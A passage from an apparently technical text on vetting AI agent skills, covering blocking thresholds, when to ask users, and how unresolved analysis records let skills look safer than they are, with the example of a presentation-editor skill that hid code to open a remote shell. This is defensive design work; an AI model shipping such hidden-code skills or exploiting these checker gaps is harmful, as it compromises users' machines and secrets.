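With 6 per cent precision, automatic blocking would refuse about 15 honest skills for every malicious one it stopped. That makes sense only if letting a malicious skill through is at least 15 times as harmful as refusing an honest one. That might be true for a bank, but a public registry that blocked this many honest skills would soon lose its authors. A score or a model's verdict with this precision should therefore lead to a review or a question.

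A checker can *block* a skill when definite records show something that its purpose cannot explain. The presentation editor that opened a remote shell is a clear case, once the analyser has decoded the hidden code. The same operation in a tool for testing network defences should go to a reviewer. Execution-aware validation similarly lets a skill's stated purpose excuse a suspicious pattern, but not a compiled file that does not match its source. In an ablation test, turning off this review of purpose changed neither recall nor the false-positive rate, so its benefit is unproven.

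The quality of the evidence matters as much as the type of operation. If a language model reports an operation that matches no line in the skill, that report should not be enough on its own to block the skill.

*Asking* is appropriate when the decision depends on something only the user or their organisation knows, such as whether they trust a new host or want a folder emptied. The checker should build the question directly from the records. For notes-backup, the question could be "Send your notes settings and `NOTES_TOKEN` to api.notes.example?" A user can answer that more sensibly than "This skill has a risk score of 52. Continue?" If the checker stores the answer for that combination of data and host, it does not have to ask again at every backup.

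The checker can *allow* operations with known targets that existing permissions cover, such as reading the skill's own templates. It can also allow reading a secret if every use of the secret is visible and approved. The checker therefore does not need a separate question about line 4 of notes-backup, which reads the token that line 6 sends.

Unresolved records need an explicit place in each rule, because otherwise they can make a skill look safer than it is:

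| Rule | What goes wrong | Safer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Declared and actual operations | an unknown operation matches no type, so the comparison drops it | report the comparison as incomplete |
| Allowlist | the rule has no target to check | treat an unknown target as not approved |
| Forbidden flows | a flow with a missing link does not count | report a possible flow |
| Risk score | the operation adds no points | show the number of unresolved records beside the score |

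Execution-aware validation attaches unresolved items to its result as notes for a reviewer. Its verdict can only be "harmful" or "harmless", and a skill with unresolved items but no other findings is labelled harmless. A registry that automatically published every "harmless" skill would publish some that still needed review. A third verdict, "incomplete", would let the registry hold those skills back.

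A run-time check is suitable when the host is unresolved. But if the script would send a secret to that host, the upload should wait until the user has approved the real address. If the type of operation is also unknown, the script should run only in a sandbox without access to private data, or not at all.

With this approach, the checker asks the user at most two questions about notes-backup. The first is about the upload on line 6. The second is about the repository that `git pull` would update, and the checker can show the user that folder's name. If the author releases a new version, the checker can compare the two lists of records and ask only about what changed.
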